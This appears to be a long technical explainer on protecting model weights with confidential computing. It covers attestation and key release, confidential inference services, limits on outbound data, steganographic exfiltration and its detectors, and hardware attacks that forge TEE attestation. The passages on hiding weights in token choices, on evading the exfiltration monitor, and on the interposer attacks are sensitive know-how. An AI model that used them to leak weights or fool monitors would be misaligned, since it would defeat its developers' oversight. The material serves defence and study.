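The verifier uses the matching public key to check the signature, then follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root key and confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked any certificate in it. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the processor's own firmware is recent enough.

At this point the verifier knows that a genuine, up-to-date TEE has just produced the report. kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) points out that this is not enough to trust the workload, since a thief can buy a genuine processor too. The verifier still has to compare the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the approved software is known to produce.

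### Checking the processor and the GPU together

The GPU uses its own key to sign a separate report on its firmware and settings, including whether confidential mode is on. The verifier can check this report itself or send it to NVIDIA's online attestation service. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, can forward the report to NVIDIA, check the signature on the reply and copy the results into its own signed token. A developer who uses Trust Authority this way depends on both Intel and NVIDIA to keep their services running and report results honestly.

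Neither report is enough alone. A genuine GPU in confidential mode could be attached to an ordinary virtual machine, where the host can read the weights before they reach the GPU. The host could also read the weights from the memory of an ordinary GPU attached to a genuine CVM. Intel advises checking both reports, because the GPU relies on the CVM to verify it and to manage the data that passes between them.

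The two reports must also come from the same machine, or an operator could combine one machine's CVM report with another machine's GPU report. The CVM and its GPU agree on session keys at start-up, and Chantasantitam and colleagues use this exchange to tie all later traffic to the GPU that the CVM has checked. They also include the GPU's attestation in the evidence that the CVM's hardware signs.

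### One key release, from start to finish

Take again the ministry that wants to run a developer's model on its own premises. The weights are a 140-gigabyte file, and the hash values below are invented and shortened. The exchange could go like this:

1. The developer builds the disk image for the CVM, with the serving program in it, and works out that its measurement should be 3fa9.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with a random data key and sends the ministry the encrypted file and the image.
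3. The developer gives the data key to a key broker, a service that releases a key only to a machine whose attestation meets a policy. This policy demands a TDX processor with current firmware, an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, and the measurement 3fa9.
4. The ministry starts the CVM. The software inside creates a temporary key pair and asks the broker for a nonce.
5. The software puts the nonce and a hash of the temporary public key into the report, so that the hardware's signature covers both. It sends this to the broker with the public key and the GPU's report.
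6. The broker checks everything against the policy. It then encrypts the data key with the temporary public key, which "seals" it to that CVM.
7. The CVM opens the sealed data key with its temporary private key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPU over the encrypted connection.

The broker's reply must be sealed because it crosses the ministry's network. An administrator there could forward an approved CVM's report to the broker from another computer and receive the reply, but could not open it without the private key inside the CVM. Substituting a different public key would not help, because its hash would not match the one in the signed report.

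Suppose the administrator changes one configuration file so that the serving program writes its memory to an ordinary disk when it crashes. The kernel will not read the altered part of the disk, so the machine will not start unless the administrator also replaces the disk hash in the start-up settings, which changes the measurement.

| What the broker checks | Approved image | One file changed |
|---|---|---|
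| Signature and certificate chain | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce | Matches | Matches |
| GPU report | Genuine, confidential mode on | Genuine, confidential mode on |
| Measurement of the CVM | 3fa9, on the list | c07e, not on the list |
| Reply | Sealed data key | Refusal |

The hardware works correctly in both cases. In the second, it signs an accurate report about the wrong software, and the ministry has an encrypted file it cannot open.

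Even a harmless change, such as a security update, alters the measurement, so the ministry's CVM gets no key until the developer adds the new value to the policy. The developer should then remove the old value. Otherwise the ministry, or an intruder in its systems, could restart the old version and exploit the flaw that the update fixed.

The broker is an attractive target because it holds the data key. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider places the keys and the policy in a key management system on the customer's premises. With this design, the ministry would house both the encrypted weights and the key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* does not claim to protect against a compromised key-release administrator. The developer could defend a broker more easily on its own servers, but the ministry might not want its machine to depend on an outside connection.

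Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the company runs its broker inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM). This makes the broker harder to break into, but the developer then has to attest the broker before entrusting it with the key.

### Confidential Containers

Few companies write this exchange themselves. A common open-source implementation is Confidential Containers, for Kubernetes. Kubernetes runs programs in "pods" of one or more containers. Ordinary pods share the host's kernel, but Confidential Containers puts each pod in its own small CVM. The CVM downloads and unpacks the container image internally, so the host never handles the image's contents unencrypted. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* recommends this set-up for running proprietary models on other people's machines,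 and says the applications do not need rewriting.

Two helper programs run inside the CVM. The Attestation Agent collects the hardware's evidence, and the Confidential Data Hub receives secrets and passes them to the application. The broker's side, a set of services named Trustee, runs elsewhere:

| Trustee service | What it does |
|---|---|
| Key Broker Service | Receives the evidence and releases secrets |
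| Attestation Service | Verifies the evidence |
| Reference Value Provider Service | Stores the approved measurements |

The Attestation Agent sends its evidence to the Key Broker Service, which forwards it to the Attestation Service. If the evidence passes, the agent receives a signed token recording the result and uses it to request a particular secret. The Key Broker Service then fetches the secret and delivers it to the Confidential Data Hub.

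Confidential Containers' *Policies* describes two separate policies that govern this exchange. The attestation policy defines how to judge a machine's evidence, and the resource policy defines which workload may have which secret. A company can therefore accept a hundred machines as genuine but give the key to its most valuable model to only two of them. By default, Trustee refuses any request without valid evidence.

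A third policy works inside the CVM and limits what Kubernetes can make the pod do. If written correctly, it can prevent the problem described earlier, in which a Kubernetes administrator opens a command line inside a CVM.

Confidential AI instead put a whole Kubernetes node, the machine on which many pods run, inside one CVM. The CVM's attestation covers what the node loads at launch, but Kubernetes chooses the containers later. Two pods running different programs on the same node therefore had the same attestation, and either could have fetched the other's secrets. The company had to add a separate way to identify each workload. Its broker now withholds the key even from the approved program if someone starts it with different options.

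Weights need packaging as well as a key. Red Hat, which sells Kubernetes software, is experimenting with shipping them as encrypted container images, which existing tools can distribute. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025), the user also checks the attestation before sending any data, to find out how that data will be handled. Some complete inference services also work this way.

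### Weights that leave the builder's servers

In the ministry example, the release conditions exist only in the broker's settings. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a draft open standard that the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, puts such conditions in a signed file that accompanies the model. OPAQUE intends it for customers who, like the ministry, insist on running a valuable model on infrastructure they control.

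The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and the custodian, who operates the key-release service, both sign it. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains that the manifest lets a reviewer see in one place which model and software the parties agreed on. The broker must be set beforehand to accept a particular manifest, because a customer could otherwise write a more permissive one and sign it with other keys.

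The key exchange is much like the one in the ministry example, with a single-use challenge, evidence from the processor and GPU, and a sealed key. WCM mainly adds the jointly signed policy, rules for models derived from the original, and a permission that expires.

WCM requires the serving software to renew its permission at set intervals, which lets a builder revoke access even though it cannot take back a key from a customer's machine. If the builder withdraws access, the next renewal fails, and the software has to stop serving the model and wipe the key. With a 24-hour interval, for example, a customer could keep using the model for up to a day after the withdrawal. A shorter interval would cut that time, but the service would also go down sooner whenever the broker was unreachable.

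This depends on the approved software working correctly. The software needs a clock that the host cannot turn back. It also needs to erase the decrypted weights, since wiping the key leaves any copy already in the GPU's memory. Siddique acknowledges that deployment teams must connect renewal to their own serving software, and that a status change in a Python program does not prove that anything was erased from memory.

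OPAQUE's public demonstration does not test any of this on real hardware or show the sealed delivery of the key. When Siddique ran it with an approved measurement, the broker released the key. When he supplied a measurement that was not on the list, the broker refused. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the whole exchange ran in one ordinary Python process. The evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder and no model was loaded.

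The reference software passed all 91 cases in the accompanying test suite. The processor tests use made-up certificate roots, and the suite omits the cryptographic check of the GPU. The results are evidence that the program's logic follows the specification, but they give no evidence about a particular server.

OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These runs would be better evidence, but the claim comes from the company. Pogorelec notes that checking the signature also cannot detect a report forged with a signing key that an attacker has extracted from a chip.

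### Proving a statement about a model

A regulator may care less about which program is running than about how a model was trained and tested. For example, it may want to know whether the company used the licensed dataset and whether the model got the advertised test score. The company may be unwilling to hand over the model or the data for checking.

Property attestation lets the company prove such a statement without revealing either. PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, does this for language models with a TDX machine and an H100. To prove how a model was fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose), software in the CVM hashes the original model, the settings and the dataset as it reads them. It then trains the model and hashes the result. The hardware signs a report containing these hashes, the name of the operation and a challenge.

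Someone who trusts this software can conclude that the model with hash *X* came from the model with hash *Y* and the dataset with hash *Z*. To know which model and dataset *Y* and *Z* identify, the regulator needs reference values from a trusted party, perhaps an auditor who has examined the dataset. Attestations can also form a chain. If the first documents how model *X* was trained, a second could show that the same model gave a certain answer to a certain question.

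Large datasets do not fit into protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the host can alter at any moment. Hashing the dataset once at the start would therefore not show what the training program later read. PAL\*M instead hashes each record when the program reads it. However, training programs usually read records in random order, and extending a register with the hashes would give a different result for each order.

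PAL\*M uses a multiset hash instead, which turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together:

MSH = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d*ₙ ‖ *n*),

where *d*ᵢ is record number *i*, *h* turns it into a number, and the multiplication is done modulo a 2,048-bit prime, which keeps the product from growing. The order of multiplication does not affect the result. The record's number is part of each factor so that the host cannot swap records. If the program asks for record 5 and the host supplies record 9, the factor is *h*(*d*₉ ‖ 5) instead of *h*(*d*₅ ‖ 5), and the product comes out wrong.

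Chantasantitam and colleagues compared running work with PAL\*M to running the same work in the same kind of CVM without the extra hashing. In the table, "on disk" means the software used the multiset hash.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, dataset in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| Training GPT-2, dataset on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
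| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, dataset on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
| Testing Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions, dataset on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single-question test | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 198% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, session of 50 prompts | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 12.8% |
| Computing statistics of a text collection, dataset on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 74% |

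These percentages are higher than the published ones because Chantasantitam and colleagues divide the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M instead of the time without it. The figure in their abstract is less than 11 per cent for common operations, but two of these tasks exceed that even by their method, at 11.24 and 11.39 per cent.

The relative overhead of hashing depends mostly on how much other work the machine does. Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, which adds little to the time needed to train on it but a lot to the time needed to count its words. Hashing for Llama took 27 to 28 seconds in both the single-question test and the 50-prompt session, presumably because most of that time went into the 15-gigabyte model. The overhead per answer is therefore high when a session has only one question.

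The main alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer, but Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for verifying a single training step of VGG11, an older image-recognition network. PAL\*M is far more practical. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked its protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for logical flaws in security protocols, and found that an attacker who controls the host could not forge a statement under their assumptions, which exclude physical attacks and leaks through timing or other side channels.

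The largest model trained from scratch in the PAL\*M paper has 124 million weights and fits easily on one GPU. The paper leaves training across many machines to future work, so nobody can yet assume that PAL\*M would suit training a leading model.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Attestation identifies code but does not show that the code is correct. Siddique points out that if the approved serving program can export weights, the attested program can too. NVIDIA likewise excludes vulnerable serving software and a malicious disk image supplied by the model provider from the threats it covers. The second exclusion directly affects the ministry, because the developer built the image that will read the ministry's files. NVIDIA suggests that the parties may need a source-code review, an outside audit or evidence from a reproducible build.

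PAL\*M has a similar limit. It can prove that a model came from a certain dataset or got a certain test score, but neither proof rules out a backdoor.

In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for Confidential Containers, the supplier of the confidential computing software and the platform operator register the reference values. But the developer is trying to protect the weights from the operator. If the ministry's administrator could add c07e to the approved list, every check would pass and the broker would release the key to the altered machine. The developer should therefore control the list, or at least have to approve each entry. Anyone else who wants to know what software a value represents needs that software and a way to rebuild it.

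A check at start-up is also weak evidence of what happens later. Suppose an attacker takes control of the serving program by sending it a request that exploits a flaw. The attacker's code runs inside the CVM and can read the weights, but the launch measurement is still 3fa9. Repeating the attestation would give the same value with a fresh signature, and a WCM renewal based on it would succeed. Software can extend a register when it loads something new, but an attacker who has taken over the program would skip that step.

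To leave an attacker fewer ways in, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies a minimal operating system for the CVM, without remote login or a command line for the most privileged user. These restrictions are part of the measured image, so the broker can at least refuse the key to a machine that starts without them.

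## How confidential inference services are built, and how weights could still leave them

A company that runs a model for other people has two secrets on the same machine, the weights and the users' prompts, and the owners of those secrets may not trust each other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, distinguishes three parties. The model owner wants to hide the weights and the architecture. The data owner, usually the user, wants to hide the prompts and answers. The service provider runs the machines and wants to assure the other two that it can read neither. (Pattern Labs, a security company, has since renamed itself Irregular.)

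One organisation often fills two of these roles. The ministry in the earlier example was both data owner and service provider. When Google runs its own model on its own machines, the user's data is the secret that needs protecting from Google.

### Anthropic's small loader

The software that serves a large model is large, and engineers change it constantly, so auditing every version before it may touch the weights would be very hard. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, describes a way to keep most of that software away from the weights. A small trusted program, the loader, accepts encrypted data, decrypts it, passes it to the GPU or other accelerator, starts the calculation and returns the encrypted result. The rest of the server can send requests to the loader but never handles decrypted data.

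The loader treats the architecture and the weights as data, so it contains no secrets and can run many different models without changing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all three parties to be able to read its source code, because the loader could leak the owner's weights or the user's prompts. They also recommend a build that the other parties can repeat, because whoever compiles the code could still add something that isn't in the source.

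Anthropic's version appears to the rest of the server as a "virtual accelerator". It accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, and the signature is meant to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the code. A signed program works on decrypted weights, so the owner must trust the build server and the reviewers as well as the loader.

The design confines the weights more tightly than users' prompts. The weights appear unencrypted only behind the loader, while prompts also appear unencrypted on the API server, which receives each request and turns it into tokens.

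The key to the weights can be kept in three places, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic find a drawback in each:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient. But an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account could edit the release policy, fetch the encrypted weights from the same cloud and decrypt them. The provider could do this too.
- A key service on the model owner's own machine avoids that risk, but the owner has to build it securely, make it check attestations correctly and connect it over an outside network.
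- A key service inside the TEE never lets the key out, as RAND requires from its fourth level upwards. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, however, so the key may survive only while the TEE keeps running.

For very dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. It also points out that if the model was trained outside a TEE, an unencrypted copy of the weights already exists. The owner would have to destroy that copy or move the last stages of training into a TEE.

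In June 2025 Anthropic was building only part of this:

| Part of the design | Status in Anthropic's post |
|---|---|
| Loader in a separate virtual machine, accepting only signed programs | Under construction |
| Measured start-up and disabled debugging | Achievable with widely supported methods |
| Encrypted memory shared with the accelerator | Not yet well established |
| Other parties checking the code and running their own key servers | Under exploration |
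| Outbound limits in the loader, or a safety classifier's signature before the model may run | Possible later additions |

The third row matters most. The paper assumes that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host. Anthropic wrote that for the time being it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the buildings. The system it was building would therefore have limited what an intruder in Anthropic's serving software could reach, but it would not have kept out a dishonest cloud operator. Anthropic called the post a sketch of early research, and the press account of its August 2026 security controls gives no sign that the loader protects Claude's weights today.

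### Services that hide prompts from their operator

Apple, Google and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offer services whose main purpose is to protect the user's data.

| Design | Main secret | Protected from | Who checks the attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's loader | Weights | Intruders in the serving software | Anthropic's key server |
| Model on a customer's premises | Weights | The customer | The developer's key broker |
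| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Prompts | Apple | The user's device |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Prompts | Insiders at Google | Google's own systems |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Prompts | Cohere and the cloud provider | The customer's software, with Intel's service on Intel machines |

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it, and Apple publishes the software images for researchers to inspect.

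Private AI Compute does a similar job for Google's Pixel phones. Google's *Private AI Compute* gives Magic Cue suggestions and summaries of voice recordings as examples. Gemini runs on Google's TPU chips, on machines that allow no remote login, and the surrounding services run in AMD-based CVMs. A third-party relay hides the phone's network address. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises that user data is "not available to anyone other than the user, including Google".

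*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 100 person-day audit of Google's service by the security firm NCC Group. The auditors found strong protection against a malicious insider, but concluded that Google as an organisation could still extract user data. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software. A Google system called Keystore holds the private key and uses it only for a server with a valid token. Another system, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation. If Google made Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server, that server could send out a copy of the data.

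Anderson and colleagues call this power unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that process the data. That is a good argument about the chips, and it applies equally to Apple, but it is not a reason for the phone to leave the attestation check to Google. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. For now, they can compare the server programs with hashes in a public ledger, which identify each program without showing what it does. The auditors saw more, including source code, but their audit did not cover the AMD-based platform.

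Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere launched the encrypted version of Model Vault on 16 September 2026. The service combines Intel or AMD CVMs with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. A program on the customer's side sends nothing until the attestation passes, then encrypts the prompt with a key generated inside the TEE. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, every response carries an attestation certificate. Cohere can still see which model the customer uses and the timing and size of the traffic.

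How much an auditor could verify later depends on the processor. Intel's Trust Authority signs the attestation result on Intel machines. On AMD machines, the customer's own program signs it with a temporary key, and Cohere acknowledges that a third party therefore cannot verify the result afterwards.

It is also unclear how much of the code customers can read. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the container images as open source, apart from some closed firmware at a lower level. Kerner, however, reported at the launch that Cohere still planned to open the full serving stack. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the software.

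A post on the Perfect Forward newsletter, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, argues that this kind of boundary also protects weights, because a thief would have to break the same protections that secure the prompts. That holds only if the software inside the boundary does not itself leak the weights.

### Flaws and permitted connections

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways an intruder could take over an attested program without the launch measurement revealing it. The program inside the TEE has to interpret data from outside, and a bug in the code that does this could let an attacker run their own instructions through a malformed file or request. The host also carries the network traffic, so it could pose as a name server and send harmful replies. Every library in the image adds code that may have flaws, so they recommend starting from an empty image and adding only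 what the loader needs.

Weights can also leave without a break-in. Suppose the engineers allow the serving program to upload crash reports to a storage service, and a report contains a copy of the program's memory, including the weights. The program has done what its owners permitted, and its attestation is correct. Lists of permitted destinations also become outdated. A new version of the program may no longer need a connection that an old version used, but the connection stays permitted until somebody removes it from the list.

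Google's policy for Private AI Compute is to block all outbound data by default and make exceptions based on each item's sensitivity. NCC Group's review covered the outbound access lists and the handling of crash reports. For models on customers' machines, NVIDIA recommends that the parties agree on network paths and logging rules before anyone releases a key.

### How long a terabyte takes

Some data has to leave, because users need their answers. A limit on outbound traffic takes advantage of the difference in size between an answer and a model. If the weights take up *s* bytes and the attacker can send *r* bytes per second through each of *n* exits, the theft takes

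*t* = *s* / (*n* × *r*).

Sending one terabyte (10¹² bytes) through a single exit at one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Compression shortens this in proportion. An attacker could round each weight from 16 bits to eight, which halves the file and cuts the time to 5.8 days, or to four bits, which cuts it to 2.9 days. The rounded model would perform somewhat worse, but many people run models in such formats.

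Sending the weights out through many servers at once helps the attacker even more. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers a case in which 10,000 compromised servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. At one megabyte per second each, even the uncompressed terabyte would be gone in 100 seconds. A useful limit on outgoing data therefore has to cover the total across all servers, and something the attacker doesn't control has to enforce it.

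The total cannot be very low. According to Rinberg and colleagues, inference providers often handle hundreds of gigabytes of traffic a day. One megabyte per second carries 86 gigabytes a day, or roughly 250,000 tokens per second at about four bytes per token.

When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it described limits on outbound traffic as a way to both slow and detect theft. Unusual bandwidth use reveals a possible leak, and security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic expected that "over time" the limits would become so low that taking the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. This suggests that the 2025 limits were not yet that low.

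### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A patient attacker can stay below the limit and hide the weights in normal-looking text, a technique called steganography. Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" almost equal probability as the next word. A compromised server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The user would notice nothing, but an accomplice who received the answers could collect the bits.

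To catch this, Rinberg and colleagues replay the prompt on a separate, trusted server. Models choose tokens partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called the seed, so a second machine can repeat the choice. In one common method, the model gives each candidate token *i* a score ℓᵢ, the seed determines a random number *g*ᵢ, and the server should choose the token with the highest value of

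ℓᵢ / *T* + *g*ᵢ,

where *T* is a setting that controls how varied the text is. If the server returned a different token, something went wrong, though it may only have been a rounding difference between GPUs. Such differences mostly matter when the two best candidates are nearly tied, which is also the best place to hide a bit.

Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, their detector leaves an attacker less than 0.5 per cent of the normal capacity for hidden data. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. They give the false-alarm rate as 10⁻² in the abstract but as 10⁻² per cent in their list of contributions, a hundredfold difference that would matter to a busy service.

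The method works only if the owner controls the seed and keeps the verifying server uncompromised. It does not detect weights that a model reveals through its intended behaviour. It also needs the prompts, so a company that hides them from its own staff would have to run the verifier inside another TEE.

A follow-up exposes a more practical problem. The 2025 paper sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous but leaves open when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, an alarm at the first dangerous token. An attacker who did not know the seed never triggered it, because the attack used only tokens that the model ranked highly. Honest traffic triggered it in every test stream, because rounding differences occasionally affected lower-ranked tokens. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, is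 an author of both papers.)

Their replacement collects evidence across whole answers. It starts with a score of 1 and after each answer multiplies the score by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets the size of the step. With *q* = 0.05 and λ = 10, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 10.5 and a clean one halves it. On honest traffic the score has no tendency to rise, like the money of a gambler in a game that is fair or worse, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. The full method averages seven such scores, for mismatches of different severity, and raises the alarm at 200. With an allowance for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1 per cent however long the monitoring lasts.

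The researchers tested the method on streams of 250 answers, against one attacker without the seed and a stronger one who knew it and altered only near-ties:

| Model | Without the seed: median answers until alarm | With the seed: highest rate tested, in bits per token | With the seed: streams caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.0357 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
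| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.0474 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.0304 | 0% |

No honest stream triggered an alarm, but all the streams were resampled from a small set of answers. The guarantee also assumes that users keep sending the same mix of prompts to the same model on the same software. The two models on which the stronger attacker mostly escaped detection produce more honest mismatches, which help hide the attack.

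At 0.0304 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, or almost nine months even for a service that wrote a trillion tokens a day. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the average length in this test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slow leaks of small secrets remain possible. A leaked key could be enough in the ministry example, because the ministry already has the encrypted weights and lacks only the key. The loader should therefore erase the key from memory as soon as it has decrypted the weights, so that a later intruder cannot find it.

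### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

An attacker can also try to bypass the serving software and read data directly from the GPU's memory or its PCIe connection to the processor. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) aims to make that data useless. Serving programs normally store a model's layers in order, in large unbroken blocks, so a copy of the memory is easy to interpret. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across the memory in two-megabyte pieces. The GPU's address table records where each piece is, so the model still runs as usual. CloakLM also fills the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data across it.

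Jain and colleagues reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory in about eight hours without this protection, but couldn't reconstruct even a 64-megabyte model in the same time with it. The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Loading a model took 9 to 36 seconds longer, but the answers came as fast as before. A second test used software to imitate a listening device on the PCIe connection. In that test, the protection reduced the accuracy of a stolen image classifier from about 0.9 to 0.5, close to guessing.

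CloakLM defeated the reconstruction methods it was tested against. Those methods relied on unbroken blocks, and the memory attack then tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. A 64-megabyte model has 32 pieces, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. But each piece still contains real, unencrypted weights. If an attacker could tell statistically whether a single piece was in the right place, 528 trials would be enough to order all 32. Jain and colleagues did not test such an attack, and they describe their aim as making theft harder rather than keeping the weights secret.

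CloakLM also assumes that the host's operating system, hypervisor and drivers are trustworthy. Jain and colleagues intend it to supplement confidential computing. It could help a developer who trusts the rented machine but not the hardware around it. It would offer no protection by itself on the ministry's premises, where the customer controls the host.

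## How trusted execution environments have been broken

Key brokers, loaders and encrypted inference services all depend on the processor to keep data secret. Researchers have repeatedly shown that this protection can fail. Some attacks use a device attached to the memory, some run from the host's software, and others only measure how long operations take. Most recover something much smaller than a model's weights, such as a signing key, but that can be enough to obtain the weights.

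### Why equal data gives equal ciphertext

A server's memory sits in separate modules, and the wires between them and the processor form the memory bus. Whatever a CVM stores in memory crosses this bus in encrypted form. Intel's server processors use a method named AES-XTS, which turns a 16-byte block with content *P* into the ciphertext

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *E* is encryption with a secret key, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and *T* is a mask that the processor computes from the block's address and a second key. The keys stay the same while the CVM runs, so the ciphertext depends only on the address and the content. The same content looks different at another address, but at the same address it always looks the same. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic.

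Suppose a program writes the answer to a yes-or-no question to the same memory address four times. The ciphertexts below are invented and shortened.

| Write | Content | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a changing counter mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 8c41 | 5d07 |
| 2 | no | 8c41 | b93e |
| 3 | yes | e27b | 1fa6 |
| 4 | no | 8c41 | c480 |

Someone who sees only the third column can tell that the third answer differed from the others. If they also know that the program always starts with "no", they can read all four answers without the key. They learn nothing from the fourth column. NVIDIA encrypts the PCIe link to the GPU in the second way, and in its H100 white paper it calls repeated ciphertext on that link "unacceptable" because an attacker could learn from it.

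This attack works much better on cryptographic code than on stored weights. A block holds eight 16-bit weights, which allows 2¹²⁸ possible contents, far too many to list with their ciphertexts. Signing code, by contrast, often looks up entries in a small table, using a few bits of a secret number to choose each one. An observer who has learned the ciphertext of each entry can watch the lookups and recover the secret a few bits at a time.

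The bus also carries addresses. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues attacked a system that did not encrypt them (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). They could see which parts of memory a program used, but not what it stored there. Addresses reveal little about the values of a model's weights, but they might reveal which "experts" a mixture-of-experts model used for a request.

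### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

The processor checks who owns each memory address to stop the host from reading or replacing a CVM's pages. BadRAM gets around this check by making a memory module misreport its size. Two addresses that the processor treats as separate then refer to the same memory location, so the host can reach the CVM's ciphertext through the address it owns. The host still can't decrypt the data, but it can replace it with an old copy. Current server processors lack the replay protection that earlier ones had.

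A processor can check for duplicate addresses when it starts. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) explains that Battering RAM evades this check with a cheap interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The duplicates appear only after the machine has started, so the title of the Battering RAM paper, listed in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), calls the method "dynamic memory aliasing".

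WireTap also uses an interposer, but only to observe memory traffic. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of measuring equipment, the researchers wrote known values to memory and built a dictionary of the resulting ciphertexts. They used it to recover the key that Intel's quoting enclave uses to sign attestation reports. Extracting the key took 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Keysight puts the cost of the interposers for the two attacks at $50 to $1,000.

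### TEE.fail

WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, some of whom had worked on WireTap, announced a similar attack that works on DDR5, which current servers use. In their paper, *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues tested the attack on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's announcement also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

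The attacker needs to open the server and connect an interposer to a memory module. They also need control of the host's operating system, to steer the target data onto that module and force it out of the processor's caches. The owner of a machine has both kinds of access, and a cloud technician with an administrator's password might too. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a set-up.

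On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues recovered the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the key that the quoting enclave uses to sign its reports. With it, they could create their own signing key outside any enclave, certify it and sign any report they liked. The machine had all its security updates, and Intel's check rated it "UpToDate".

The result on AMD was narrower. Zen 5 has a feature that hides a CVM's ciphertext from the host's software, but an interposer reads the bus directly. Chuang and colleagues used one to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran inside a CVM. They claim to have extracted attestation keys only from Intel's technologies, although the security blog Unmitigated Risk says TEE.fail extracted them from AMD's as well.

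Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from a GPU either. Normally the CVM checks its GPU, so a verifier who trusts the CVM can also trust the GPU. Here there was no CVM, and the report of one was forged. They tried this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running containers under TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's check while running with no TEE protection.

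Binding the GPU's report into the evidence that the CVM signs, as PAL\*M does, would not stop this, because the attacker now signs that evidence. The sealed package around the GPU's memory does not help either, because the attacker can obtain the key to the weights and decrypt them on an ordinary computer, without using the interposer to read them from that memory.

### Why one leaked key harms everyone

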